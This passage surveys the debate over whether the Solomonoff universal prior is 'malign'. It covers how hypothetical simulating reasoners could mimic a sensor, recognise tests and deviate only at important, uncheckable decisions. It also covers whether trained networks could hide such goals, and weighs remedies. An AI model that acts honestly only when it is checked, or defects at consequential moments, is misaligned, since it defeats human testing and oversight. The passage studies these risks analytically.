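In Christiano's version of the argument, the forecaster can reason about what the universal prior contains without anyone having to run the reasoners' program. In that case, the reasoners have a motive to act only if they think their choice is suitably linked to the forecaster's beliefs about them. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him mainly on this point, which resembles the dispute over whether to cooperate with a copy of oneself.

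He thinks the reasoners could make the attempt without losing much influence. If they decide at random, with a probability of 1 percent, whether to make it, their program loses only about 7 bits. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the combined weight, and halving their weight still leaves them with 99.8 percent. Cohen objects that sensible agents would not gamble like this, since a 1 percent chance of buying something also brings only 1 percent of the benefit. Christiano answers that influence does not fall in proportion to weight as long as the reasoners still have far more weight than their rivals.

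Different groups of reasoners might also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu thinks one simple universe could have most of the weight, or only a few groups would care about a given decision. Even a hundred equally influential groups could each act with 1 percent probability and share the gains on average.

But the reasoners may be vulnerable to the same manipulation by others. nostalgebraist asks why they would spend resources on a practice that makes everyone's predictions less reliable, including their own. The argument works only if the manipulators differ in some way from those they manipulate, such as one side having much more computing power.

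### Few errors can still be costly

The error bounds for Solomonoff induction limit how often the reasoners can deviate. In the table with invented numbers, their program starts 250 bits ahead of the honest hypothesis. Each time the program gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million, it loses about 20 bits, so it can do this 12 times and still have more weight than the honest hypothesis.

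The bounds treat all errors of the same size alike. They allow up to about 800 wrong guesses if the honest hypothesis has 800 bits, and a single one could lead someone to run a harmful program. Solomonoff induction would correct its weights afterwards, but the harm might be permanent.

The reasoners could influence an agent such as AIXI while losing even less weight. In the safe-or-try example, they could behave like environment H and predict that Try ends all reward. AIXI would then choose Safe and never test the prediction, so the reasoners would lose no weight.

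### A problem for any reasoner?

Some people think the universal prior plays only a minor part in the argument. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes replacing the argument with a more general one. If many simulators have reason to simulate people at important moments, anyone at an important moment has reason to suspect that they are in a simulation, whatever prior they use. Anyone who acts on that suspicion may try to please the simulators.

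In a review posted below Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy writes that a reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, and it is intelligent enough to work out which kinds of universe produce simulators. The second condition matters because a hypothesis without simulators has to explain why the observations come from this particular place, while simulators would choose that place because it is important. Kosoy concludes that other priors, including those of neural networks, could have the same problem.

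On this view, it is less clear that the prior makes a mistake. If the evidence suggests that one is in a simulation, a good predictor should take the possibility seriously. Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument partly for this reason, but in 2025 he partly changed his mind. He now thinks that the universal prior does make a relevant mistake, because it does not assume that its data reach a computer that is trying to predict them. A priori, the data might as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis needs a longer description to rule these out, whereas the reasoners' program needs little extra length because the reasoners only care about decision-makers.

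Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The argument requires the other universe to meet many conditions at once, and each important moment that passes without a deviation is evidence against the argument. Moments that a short program can single out become rarer over time, so a forecaster should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, though he concedes that this could take many years.

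Others accept the argument but doubt that it matters. abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index of the debate, lists a post by Charlie Steiner with the title *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

### Proposed remedies

A speed prior would penalize the reasoners' program, which has to simulate the evolution of a civilization and then that civilization's study of other universes. But the penalty grows only logarithmically with running time. Suppose the honest hypothesis simulates our universe in 10^120 steps, and the reasoners' program needs 10^150. Under S_Kt, the extra time reduces the reasoners' lead in the invented example by about 100 bits, which still leaves them 150 bits ahead.

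A shortcut that predicts the sensor in 10^20 steps without simulating a universe would have an advantage of about 432 bits over the reasoners, but it would still have to be shorter than 982 bits, or about 123 bytes, to outweigh them. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program that solves it. Ensuring that the second program wastes no time could take longer than it saves, so the second program may still waste some time, which could go toward other goals.

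More data doesn't help as long as the reasoners imitate the sensor perfectly, because each new observation multiplies the weights of both hypotheses by the same factor. Testing the forecaster on past decisions also does little if the reasoners can recognize a test. Their hypothesis loses weight relative to the other only when they deviate, and they can wait to do so until a decision whose outcome nobody will be able to check in time.

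Xu discusses choosing the reference machine at random, based on precise historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. If the reasoners could not predict which machine the forecaster would use, they could not aim at forecasters whose prior favors them, and they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu estimated this saves them. The method would fail if some universes had enough computing power to simulate the details, or if different groups of reasoners coordinated to cover all the machines.

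A forecaster could also use the prior only for questions of little importance. Reasoners who want to influence the world would have no reason to interfere with a test of a random number generator. Xu is less sure about reasoners who simply like making accurate predictions, since they might want to make our world more predictable. The most dangerous use he discusses is Christiano's idea that a desperate humanity could use the prior to construct a utility function. That function would then control the whole future, so few decisions would be more attractive for the reasoners to influence.

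If everyone who understood the argument refused to act on the prior, nobody would gain by manipulating it. Xu notes that this fails if some civilizations do not notice the danger. Kosoy expects that a robust defense would need hypotheses that describe the whole world, including the predictor, so that the honest hypothesis no longer needs extra description length to locate the sensor.

### Computable predictors

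No real predictor includes all programs. To contain the reasoners, a computable predictor would have to give programs enough running time for the reasoners to evolve and work out what the predictor will observe. A mixture of all programs up to a fixed length and running time would therefore need an enormous time limit. The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW are far too simple to contain such reasoners.

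The reasoners would also have to predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains them. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post points out that this would be impossible if the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power. Real predictors don't, so one might find a more efficient algorithm inside itself, and that algorithm might have its own goals. Xu reports that Christiano has used roughly the same argument to claim that the implicit prior of neural networks is likely to generalize catastrophically. But Christiano has also written that the malignness of the universal prior itself is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A network whose training produced a harmful goal would be dangerous whether or not that goal involved other universes, so evidence about such goals has to come from studying trained networks.

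The original argument applies more directly to a system that thinks about the reasoners' universe without running it. Such a system might consider which universes are simple, who lives in them, and whether those inhabitants would simulate someone in its position. This would take far less computing power than a simulation, and the system could conclude that it should serve simulators that may not exist. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubts that an AI system trained in the usual way would act on such conclusions so naively, since people can consider the same argument without acting on it.
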